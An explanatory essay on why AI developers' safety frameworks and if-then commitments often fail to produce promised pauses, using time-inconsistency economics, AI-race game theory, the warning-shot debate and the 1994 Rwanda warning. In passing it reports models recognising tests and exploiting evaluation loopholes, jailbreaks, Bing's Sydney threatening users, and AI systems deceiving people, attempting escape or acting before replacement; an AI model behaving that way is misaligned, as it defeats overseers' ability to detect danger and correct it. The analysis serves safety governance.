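# Why Credible Warnings of AI Danger Fail to Trigger Pre-Committed Responses

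## What counts as a warning, a trigger and a response

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to add protections if a system turns out to be dangerous, and to delay its release or stop development if those protections are not ready. They set out these promises in documents called safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies do not always act as promised when there is credible evidence of danger. It is still an open question why they fail to, and what makes a company keep such a promise when doing so is expensive.

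On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 18 August the company went slightly further, saying that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its framework, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A model at that level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether "cannot rule out" and "may meet" were enough to trigger that requirement.

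A warning is evidence, from a test, an incident or an informed observer, that serious harm has become more likely. A trigger is a condition that an organisation sets in advance, and the pre-committed response is the action it says at that time it will take if the condition is met. With Astra, the test results were the warning, the Critical threshold was the trigger, and safeguards during development were the pre-committed response.

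### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or beats the most advanced models of its day. This paraphrases the definition in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of company promises described below.

Developers cannot tell from a frontier model's design what it will be able to do. As Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) note in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, models develop abilities that nobody programmed, and people often discover them only after release. This is the reason for capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

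Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 helped develop the idea of tying such tests to promises, describes a range of them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For biological weapons, the ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. A laboratory study can substitute a pathogen that does not spread between humans, but is still slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, to learn where expert advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about chemistry and biology. They are quick and cheap to run, but strictly easier than the real task.

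That last property affects what kind of warning a test can give. A model that fails an easy test probably cannot do the harder task, but a pass shows only that the easy test can no longer provide that reassurance. Even a failure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further tuning. The typical warning is therefore inconclusive, and OpenAI's wording about Astra is consistent with this.

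A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, use other AI systems to monitor what people ask, and try to remove dangerous knowledge from the models. They also guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. Jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to drop its restrictions, can also defeat refusals. In 2024, Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. A promise to have adequate safeguards in time therefore depends partly on research that may not succeed, so it needs stopping as a fallback.

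### The if-then commitment and where it came from

An if-then commitment has the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", with delay as the fallback. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire, and most safety frameworks call it a capability threshold. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. Y requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that cannot ensure both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice the developer would have to pause before the model reaches the tripwire, so Karnofsky recommends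 a buffer, under which the commitment takes effect once tests show that the model is close to having the ability.

The idea became public in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that then went by the name ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published its own on 19 September, by the account in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. A week later came METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed that a good policy have five components:

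- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to go on
- protections, the measures needed to contain the risk
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early signs
- response, meaning readiness to pause if protections cannot catch up
- accountability, so that others can verify all of this and criticise it

METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because the burdensome measures take effect only if the danger appears. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

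An escape clause lets a company set aside its commitments because of what other developers are doing. METR suggested one in its original proposal because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. A company could keep scaling if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other means of preventing it. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's shorter, looser version lets a company stop adhering if someone who is not adhering is close to building more capable models.

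Bengio and his co-authors used the term "if-then" before Karnofsky did, in the version of their paper that *Science* published on 20 May 2024. They asked companies to set out detailed if-then commitments, subject to independent scrutiny, as a stopgap until regulation arrived. The next day, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made roughly similar promises. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and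 the companies themselves assess whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Six set both kinds of condition, fewer than one might expect from the Seoul wording.

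### Five stages between danger and action

Responding to a dangerous ability takes five stages, all of which must work: detection, belief, classification, decision and execution. If each stage worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about a third of the time, so a system of fairly good parts can still fail more often than it works. In practice the stages are not independent, since a company under pressure to release a model may falter at several of them at once.

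*Detection* means that somebody finds the danger, and the typical failure is to miss it. Testers may miss it because they didn't work hard enough to get the model's best performance, or because the model's own behavior hides it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more often telling tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

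At the *belief* stage, the people who receive the evidence have to take it seriously. They typically fail by explaining it away, and an innocent explanation is usually available. They may attribute a high score to memorised answers to similar questions, for instance, and sometimes they are right. METR worried in 2023 about tests that constantly raise false alarms, and Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. None of METR's five components deals with this stage directly. The design more or less relies on people believing a bad result when they see it.

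Someone must then judge whether the evidence meets the trigger as the company worded it. This step is *classification*, and it typically fails through reinterpretation, which means avoiding the promised response by reading, narrowing or rewriting the trigger so that it does not apply. Triggers are often worded loosely enough to allow this. One of OpenAI's thresholds, as METR quotes it, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats, and two honest readers could disagree about "meaningful". Mengesha argues that firms resist codified triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Rewriting is harder to judge from outside. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was revising its whole framework in August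 2026, after Astra had neared the threshold. The timing alone does not show whether such a revision is meant to evade the promised response or to repair the framework.

Everyone may agree that the model meets the trigger, yet nobody orders the stop. The *decision* needs a person or body with the authority to make it, and it typically fails through postponement, either because someone asks for one more test or because it is unclear who should decide. An escape clause can also let the organisation continue without breaking the letter of the policy. The organisation's potential losses from stopping have the most influence at this step, and a trigger is binding when evading it would do the organisation more harm than complying with it.

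*Execution* means carrying out the order, by stopping training runs, securing weights or blocking requests, in a way that others can check. It typically fails when the response is smaller than announced or when outsiders can't verify it. The Seoul signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. That exception seems reasonable but is broad. Mengesha proposes that companies publish both their triggers and the process by which they decide how to act on signals. Outsiders could then identify the middle stage at which a response failed, which they can rarely do now.

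### Release delay, partial pause and full halt

Companies and journalists use the word "pause" for at least three responses. A release delay postpones customers' access to a model, though training may continue and staff may already be using the model inside the company. METR proposed a stricter rule in 2023, under which a developer unable to prevent a model's misuse for bioweapons should not deploy it internally either. A partial pause stops some development work, and a full halt stops all development of a model.

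Coverage of OpenAI's August announcement shows how easily a halt, a slowdown and a partial pause can be confused. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported a halt in its headline, but its summary described OpenAI as "slowing down development and release". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a slowdown in its headline and a pause of "frontier training efforts" underneath. Two narrower accounts described a partial pause. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) was more careful, specifying that the pause covered some runs. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) was the narrowest, limiting the pause to certain frontier training ("RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward).

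Part of the confusion arises because a large developer has many training runs under way at once, so "paused training" means little until someone says which runs and for how long. Companies also tend to announce several measures together, which headlines then reduce to one verb. "Pause" can even refer to measures unrelated to safety. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote of a "double-pause" in September. One half was a safety measure that was still only an idea, a voluntary slowdown that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating with rival laboratories. The other was a stop on new sign-ups for a $200 subscription, because demand for Astra, by then on sale, was straining the company's computers.

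### The warning-response gap

Researchers on war and peace studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines it in efforts to keep crises from turning violent. Later researchers use the term "warning-response gap" for the gap between receiving a credible warning and acting on it.

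The reasons Monnier, Benett and colleagues give in *Warning Without Response* correspond fairly well to the later stages above. They describe decision-makers who demand more data and certainty before they act, unclear triggers for response, and ambiguous mandates. Sometimes, they add, the problem is purely logistical, because the data point to an imminent conflict but nobody has the capacity in place to respond quickly. An AI company that reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready is in a similar position, and good intentions alone will not make the safeguards ready.

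Meyer and Otto (2016) argue in *How to warn* that this literature puts too much weight on political will and treats the warning itself as unproblematic. They want a clearer distinction between signs or indications and actual warnings. The same distinction applies inside an AI company. A score in an evaluation team's spreadsheet is a sign, and people with authority may not act on it until somebody explains what it means.

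The comparison is limited because most of this research concerns governments deciding how to respond to violence in other states. An AI company builds the dangerous system, tests it, interprets the results and bears the burden of the response, and it has usually written the trigger as well. It has more control over the outcome than a foreign ministry does, and more reason to interpret the evidence favorably.

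Some warnings do lead to action. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why policy-makers notice and largely accept some warnings but ignore or disbelieve others. The AI record is similarly mixed, so both the responses and the failures are evidence. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models before release because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues record in their 2026 report. Those companies acted on an inconclusive result, as a buffer requires. But they still released the models, so these cases provide little evidence of what a company does when the promised response is to stop.

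## Why a promise to stop is hard to keep, in theory

A company can promise in good faith to stop, then find that stopping looks like a mistake when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when they have to carry it out. This can happen even if nothing unexpected occurs in between.

### Time inconsistency

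Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained the problem with examples from government policy. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with costly dams and levees. If the government announces that it will never build the dams, people who think ahead will not believe it, because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist. They build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if the government withheld the patent and let everyone use the invention.

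Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that policymakers will choose in the same way later. In their two-period version, the government makes decisions π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. The public bases x₁ partly on what it expects π₂ to be. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government choosing the best π₂ ignores how expectations of π₂ affected x₁. A government planning everything from the start would have counted that effect. The two calculations give the same π₂ only if π₂ has no effect on x₁, or if x₁ has no net effect on welfare. Otherwise, the government will later want to drop the plan that was best at the outset.

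A promise to stop can be hard to keep even without greed, bad faith or shortsightedness. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. Their policymaker also considers the whole future at every step.

Like the government that offers patents, an AI company that promises to stop gets much of the benefit early, as trust from staff, customers and regulators, and bears the loss later, once a test shows danger. As in the flood plain example, if investors and customers expect the company to carry on whatever the tests show, they will pay for data centers and products that depend on its next model, and stopping then becomes more expensive. The comparison is limited, though, because the people in Kydland and Prescott's theory predict policy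 fairly well. They would not trust a promise they expected the company to break, so a company can gain from a promise it will later drop only if part of its audience believes it.

### Self-binding

One remedy is to give up the option of changing one's mind. The philosopher Jon Elster used the example of Ulysses in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to untie him. The economist Thomas Schelling described a modern case in a 1984 lecture. A clinic in Denver let cocaine users write a letter confessing their addiction, and the clinic would send it if a random laboratory test found the drug. A doctor might address his letter to the board that licensed him.

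Neither arrangement would work if the person could undo it alone. The crew held the rope, and the clinic kept the letter and ran the test. A company that writes its own safety framework, runs the tests and can amend the text can release itself from its promise, so it is restrained only by what it would lose by making the amendment.

Elster later became more doubtful about extending the idea of self-binding from individuals to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind somebody else. The same may be true inside a company if the staff who draft a safety framework want to restrain colleagues who will be under pressure to release the product.

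Money already spent does little to hold anyone to a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses game theory to study how one state could convince another that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI, and it treats "tying hands" and "sunk costs" as separate kinds of signal. A state ties its hands by arranging to suffer a loss if it breaks its word. It sinks costs by paying up front, whether or not it later keeps its word. An AI company that spends heavily on safety research may show that it is sincere, but that money is gone by the time a test comes back positive, and the company's choice then depends on what it still stands to lose.

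### What a positive test shows

Before a company weighs what it would lose by stopping, it has to decide how much to trust a test that flags its model as dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rates. The test would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so a flagged model would have an 18 in 116 chance of being dangerous, or about 15.5%.

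Someone at the company who calls every positive result a probable false alarm would therefore be right more than five times in six. This makes the belief stage harder than it sounds, because people who explain warnings away are usually not foolish, and their record will look good for a long time. Running more tests makes false alarms more common. If a company ran ten independent tests with the same 10% error rate on a safe model, the chance of at least one positive result would be about 65%.

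Repeating a test is sensible, up to a point. If a second test has the same accuracy and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, another positive result raises the chance of danger from 15.5% to about 62%. But the errors may well be related. If the model did well on both tests because it had memorised similar questions, the second result adds very little. A retest also takes time, and the company can carry on as before in the meantime without breaking its promise.

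A 15.5% chance is still nearly eight times the original 2%. Whether it is high enough to act on depends on the stakes, which the test cannot measure.

### Pause, breach or reinterpret

Suppose, again for illustration, that pausing costs the company C = 5 and a dangerous model would do harm of H = 100, in arbitrary units. The harm is whatever the company itself counts as a loss. With a 15.5% chance of danger, the expected harm from carrying on is 15.5. If the company were the only developer and a pause prevented all of that harm, pausing would leave it 10.5 better off. It should then pause at any probability above 5%, even though most of its pauses would prove unnecessary.

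Suppose that rivals carry on and build something equally dangerous, restoring a share r = 0.8 of the harm that the pause averts. The benefit of pausing is then (1 − r) × 15.5, or 3.1. The company gives up 5 by pausing, a net loss of 1.9, so a company that had made no promise would not pause.

A promise changes this by adding a penalty for carrying on. Suppose the company would face a penalty of 4 for openly breaking the promise, through lost trust, staff departures and attention from regulators, but a penalty of only 1 for reinterpreting the trigger. Pausing would mean a loss of 1.9, so the company reinterprets the trigger. If the penalty for reinterpreting were 3, the company would pause, because pausing would then be the smallest loss.

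The trigger is therefore binding only if breach and reinterpretation both cost more than complying, which has a net cost of C − (1 − r) × p × H, where p is the chance of danger. Raising the cost of open breach does not help if reinterpretation still costs less than complying. The company in the first case would still reinterpret even if the cost of breach rose from 4 to 40.

The result also changes with the circumstances. In the table below, a negative net cost means that pausing is worthwhile even without a promise.

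| Situation | Net cost of pausing | Cheapest course if reinterpretation costs 1 | Cheapest course if reinterpretation costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.9 | Reinterpret | Pause |
| Pausing costs 10 instead of 5 | 6.9 | Reinterpret | Reinterpret |
| Rivals restore half the harm instead of 80% | −2.8 | Pause | Pause |
| A second, independent test is also positive | −7.5 | Pause | Pause |

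A trigger that binds a company when it is written may stop binding as the company grows, because a pause would then cost more revenue. Reinterpreting the trigger is probably also harder when the evidence of danger is stronger. A company can easily argue that a trigger has not quite been met when the chance of danger is 15.5%, but would find that much harder at 62%.

On the same numbers, a company could still have reason to make the promise. Before any test, the chance of a positive result is 116 in 1,000, so a company that meant to keep its word would expect to lose 0.116 × 1.9, or about 0.22. If the promise earned it trust worth 1, the company would expect to gain overall by making the promise and keeping it. This is a simple example of time inconsistency, because after a positive result the company already has the trust and would only lose 1.9 by keeping its word.

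### How much rivals undo

Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses is in effect about r. In the example, pausing is worthwhile only if r is below about 0.68. At the extreme, rivals would restore all of the harm, and one company's pause would achieve nothing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this position in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic also cited competition when it revised its pause commitment.

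*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) develops this position mathematically for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. Two players each decide whether to deploy first. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, in which case the technology is worth V. If it fails, both players suffer a catastrophe of size D. When the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower's is −(1 − π)D, because it also suffers the catastrophe if the leader fails. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

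For example, if I = 10, π = 0.9 and D = 100, each player would rather deploy than be second once V passes 11.1, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 22.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the lower value stays at 11.1 and the upper one rises to about 122, so a greater danger widens the region without slowing any player down. Tan concludes that disasters short of extinction will not stop the race. If a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, a higher D even gives it more reason to deploy first.

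The conclusion depends heavily on Tan's assumption that holding back does not change the risk a player faces from its rival, which amounts to setting r at 1. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already in it and take the rival's acceleration as given.

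Rivals might also respond to a pause by slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to devote to research. If one laboratory cuts its share to the level a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way. Their response depends on how the prize is divided, and they need not reinforce the first laboratory's restraint. This suggests that r is lower than Tan assumes in at least some conditions, but the result comes from a model, and nobody has measured r for real companies.

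Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, come closest to explaining what would lower r. They begin with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their model has two identical firms, each of which advances its technology until it stops for good. Further progress raises a firm's profits but also raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

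At each moment, a firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from further progress against the chance of disaster. If another month of work would raise its profits by 2% while its rival stood still, but carried a 3% chance of disaster, the firm would prefer to stop as long as its rival stopped too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the risk exceeds the gain, because the first to stop knows that the other will notice and then want to stop as well.

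This fails if the firms are slow to detect each other's stops or distrust each other. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, then in some equilibria (outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan) both race until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a "crazy type" that will never stop, both do so in every equilibrium. Faster detection can even do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

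Stopping in this model is permanent, unlike a pause of a few weeks. A rival has less reason to follow a company that may resume next month or decide that its trigger never applied. A binding trigger could therefore hold a company to its word and also make the stop believable to rivals, which could lower r and so the net cost of stopping. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. They also find that firms race when the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

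### Warnings that rivals do not believe

If the company also wants others to slow down, it has to share the test result, and they may suspect that it is exaggerating to hold them back. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies this problem using two competing laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

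One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a physics term for a system whose state depends on its past, such as a piece of iron that stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. Laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk thresholds too high to act on, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. In terms of the earlier example, such a laboratory has no need to reinterpret its trigger, because hardly any result would meet it.

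The other result is that a laboratory that discloses selectively, to make a warning look more severe, can undermine trust in the evidence that it and its rival share. The test numbers used earlier, which are separate from the paper's model, show how much suspicion can matter. If a rival believes that a laboratory with a negative result would announce a warning anyway one time in five, the announcement means only about a 6.3% chance of danger to the rival, while a positive result means a 15.5% chance to the laboratory that ran the test. This suspicion harms an honest laboratory as much as a dishonest one.

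The paper finds that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. A laboratory with a long lead may be the first to see a new danger, but its warning would be less credible because its rivals would be the least able to check it.

### The debate over warning shots

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a "warning shot", in which an AI system does something alarming but limited, may not settle these doubts as some people hope. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anybody who wishes to can call the event a minor bug. People who expect a warning shot to make everybody take the danger seriously are treating a conclusion as if it were an observation. Someone who promises to worry once there is a warning shot is then saying little more than that they will be convinced by whatever convinces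 them.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. People found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out, much as adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them. Microsoft patched the behavior, and Sydney became a joke that people set to music. People could instead have concluded that companies do not control what their models turn into. People similarly disagree about whether Cold War near misses prove that nuclear war almost happened or that the safeguards worked. After industrial accidents, investigators often find a string of earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed.

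*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds a social explanation. He observes that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people leave the building when an alarm rings and often sit still when they see smoke. They stay because they are afraid of looking foolish in front of others. An alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky claims that no event will do the same for AGI.

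Small incidents may even make people less responsive. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems have already deceived people and tried to escape, but so clumsily that researchers have become harder to alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control similarly notes that such behavior in AI products already in use is often dismissed as "glitches". *Will there be warning shots?*, from the same supplement as *The Lemoine Effect*, argues that people could read even a disaster as a reason to speed up.

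Some pessimists expected no warning at all, because they thought a capable AI would behave well until it was sure of winning. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that this has become less plausible. Developers now replace models often, so a model that expects its successor to have different goals might make a desperate attempt before it is sure of winning. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, which makes botched attempts more likely. If that is right, there will be more incidents to learn from, but this does not answer Gwern's objection that people can explain any incident away.

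The better answer to Gwern is that people can decide in advance what an event would mean. Even the pessimistic supplement grants that clearer signs would help much more if humanity prepared for them now. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* criticizes people who merely wait for a small disaster to bring easy support. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an event is likely to change minds if it comes early enough to act on, makes a strong impression, happens quickly and is unexpected. A score on a capability test may come early enough, but it rarely meets the other conditions.

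A written trigger can make up for some of this. It does not have to surprise anyone if people agreed on its meaning before the result came in. A company could specify which score counts, which innocent explanations it will accept and how long a retest may take. An executive who wanted to call the result a bug would then have to contradict a document that colleagues had read, which is one way to raise the cost of reinterpretation from 1 to 3. Like Yudkowsky's alarm, the document would also make it less embarrassing for an employee to ask for a pause, since the employee would be following a rule.

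### When keeping the promise would be wrong

A company can decide in advance what an event means only if it has thought of that event. Economists have long made the same complaint about strict rules for central banks. Milton Friedman proposed that the money supply should grow by a fixed percentage every year. As the economics blog Uneasy Money discusses, if people suddenly want to hold more cash, such a rule forbids the central bank to supply it, and the economy has to adjust to the shortage. A looser rule would do better. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer on Kydland and Prescott's idea, claims only that restricting discretion can improve outcomes in important circumstances.

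Kydland and Prescott reached their result for a policymaker who knew exactly what each policy would do. Companies writing safety frameworks know far less than that. Suppose a company gets a positive result and then discovers that the test was broken, so the chance of danger is back at 2%. A promise with no exceptions would still require the company to pause, even though pausing would now avert an expected harm of only 0.4, after allowing for rivals, for a net loss of 4.6. Even a company with no rivals would give up 5 to avert an expected harm of 2.

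A promise can include some exceptions and still be a rule. For example, a company could write in advance that a pause ends if outside experts confirm that the test was faulty. For exceptions that nobody foresaw, it helps if amending the promise is costly but possible. With an amendment cost of 3, the company in the example pauses after a sound test, because pausing costs 1.9, and amends the promise after a broken one, because pausing would cost 4.6. Any amendment cost between 1.9 and 4.6 gives the same result. Below that range, the company would amend the promise even after a sound test, and above it, the company would pause even after a broken one.

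This works only while the stakes stay about the same. If the cost of a pause doubles to 10, its net cost after a sound test is 6.9, so the company will pay 3 to amend a promise it should keep. Outsiders might not be able to tell that amendment from the justified one, because in both cases the company would say that circumstances had changed.

A rigid promise can also require too little. A framework that covers only biological weapons and hacking has no trigger for a danger its writers did not foresee, so a company could release a model that poses that danger without breaking its promise. Flexibility allows the company to be more careful than it promised. The company could let itself add triggers freely but make them hard to remove or weaken. However, companies often revise a whole framework at once, and a single revision may add some triggers while removing or weakening others.

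## Case histories of genocide warnings that went unanswered

Governments have had a written trigger for acting against genocide since 1948, when the UN General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention. Under the Convention, genocide means killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or harming them in certain other ways, with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. Countries that join promise to prevent and punish genocide, but the Convention defines the crime much more exactly than it defines what they must do to prevent it. In 1994, while militias and soldiers in Rwanda were killing hundreds of thousands of people, US officials avoided the word "genocide" because they feared it would commit them to act. Ten years later, a US secretary of state applied the word to Darfur, in western Sudan, and said that doing so required no new action.

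### Rwanda: the cable of January 1994

In August 1993, Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led by members of the Tutsi minority. The UN sent a peacekeeping force under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire to help carry out the agreement. The 1999 report of an independent inquiry, appointed by the UN and led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, describes how the force came to be so weak. Dallaire's planning team thought it needed 4,500 troops, but UN officials doubted that the Security Council would agree to so many and asked for 2,548. The United States had suggested a symbolic force of 100.

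Waly Bacre Ndiaye, a UN human rights investigator, had already warned in an August report that attackers were choosing Tutsi victims solely because of their ethnicity, and had discussed whether this might be genocide. The people planning the force apparently did not know about his report. Dallaire told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered the number of troops if he had known about it.

The Council also gave the force a smaller job than the peace agreement had called for. The agreement had asked peacekeepers to help track down hidden weapons, but the Council asked them only to help secure Kigali, the capital, within a weapons-free area "established by the parties".

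In November Dallaire sent headquarters draft rules for the use of force that came close to an if-then commitment. If people carried out executions or attacked refugees, the force would have to use "all available means" to stop them. Headquarters never formally replied. Dallaire took the silence as approval, while another senior officer told the inquiry that he ignored the rules because they did not fit reality. The mass killing that began in April plainly met the condition, but the force did not apply the rule. Dallaire and others have blamed a lack of resources and command problems, but it can't have helped that nobody had settled whether the rule was in force.

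Dallaire's cable to New York, *Request for Protection of Informant* (11 January 1994), reported the claims of a trainer in the Interahamwe, the ruling party's armed militia. The man said the militia had trained 1,700 men and spread them around Kigali in groups of 40. He had orders to register every Tutsi in the city and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill some of the Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. He offered to lead the UN to a store of at least 135 weapons if it protected his family. Dallaire wrote that he intended to act within 36 hours, though he admitted it might be a trap.

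Kofi Annan, who then ran UN peacekeeping, and his deputy Iqbal Riza first told the peacekeepers to wait, then ruled that a raid would exceed their mandate. They wanted above all to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force. They told Dallaire and the UN's chief envoy, Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana instead, assume he knew nothing of the militia's activities, and ask him to report within 48 hours on what he had done about them. Habyarimana denied any knowledge and promised to investigate, but never reported back. The president of his party seemed unnerved and reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster.

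The cable later became famous as the "genocide fax", but its warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. Dobbs (2014) reassessed it for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, using evidence from the international tribunal that tried the organisers of the genocide. The informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, had a Tutsi mother and a Tutsi wife, which made him an odd choice to plan the killing of Tutsi. His bosses suspected him of selling the militia's weapons for personal profit. A Belgian intelligence analyst considered him unreliable because he was a deserter and might want money or asylum. The French embassy thought his information plausible but could not exclude a plot to discredit the president. Even after the genocide, the tribunal's judges doubted that the militia had trained and armed its men to exterminate Tutsi, since it might have been preparing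 for another war with the RPF.

The peacekeepers could, however, check Turatsinze's claim about weapons. On 12 January he took one of them into the party's headquarters and showed him about 50 rifles. The next evening he led them to three more stores, one of which held over 100. UN headquarters in New York still did not allow a raid. Turatsinze refused to produce his lists of Tutsi without protection, which the UN would not give him. He disappeared in February, and the UN lost its best chance of getting better evidence because it would not act on uncertain information.

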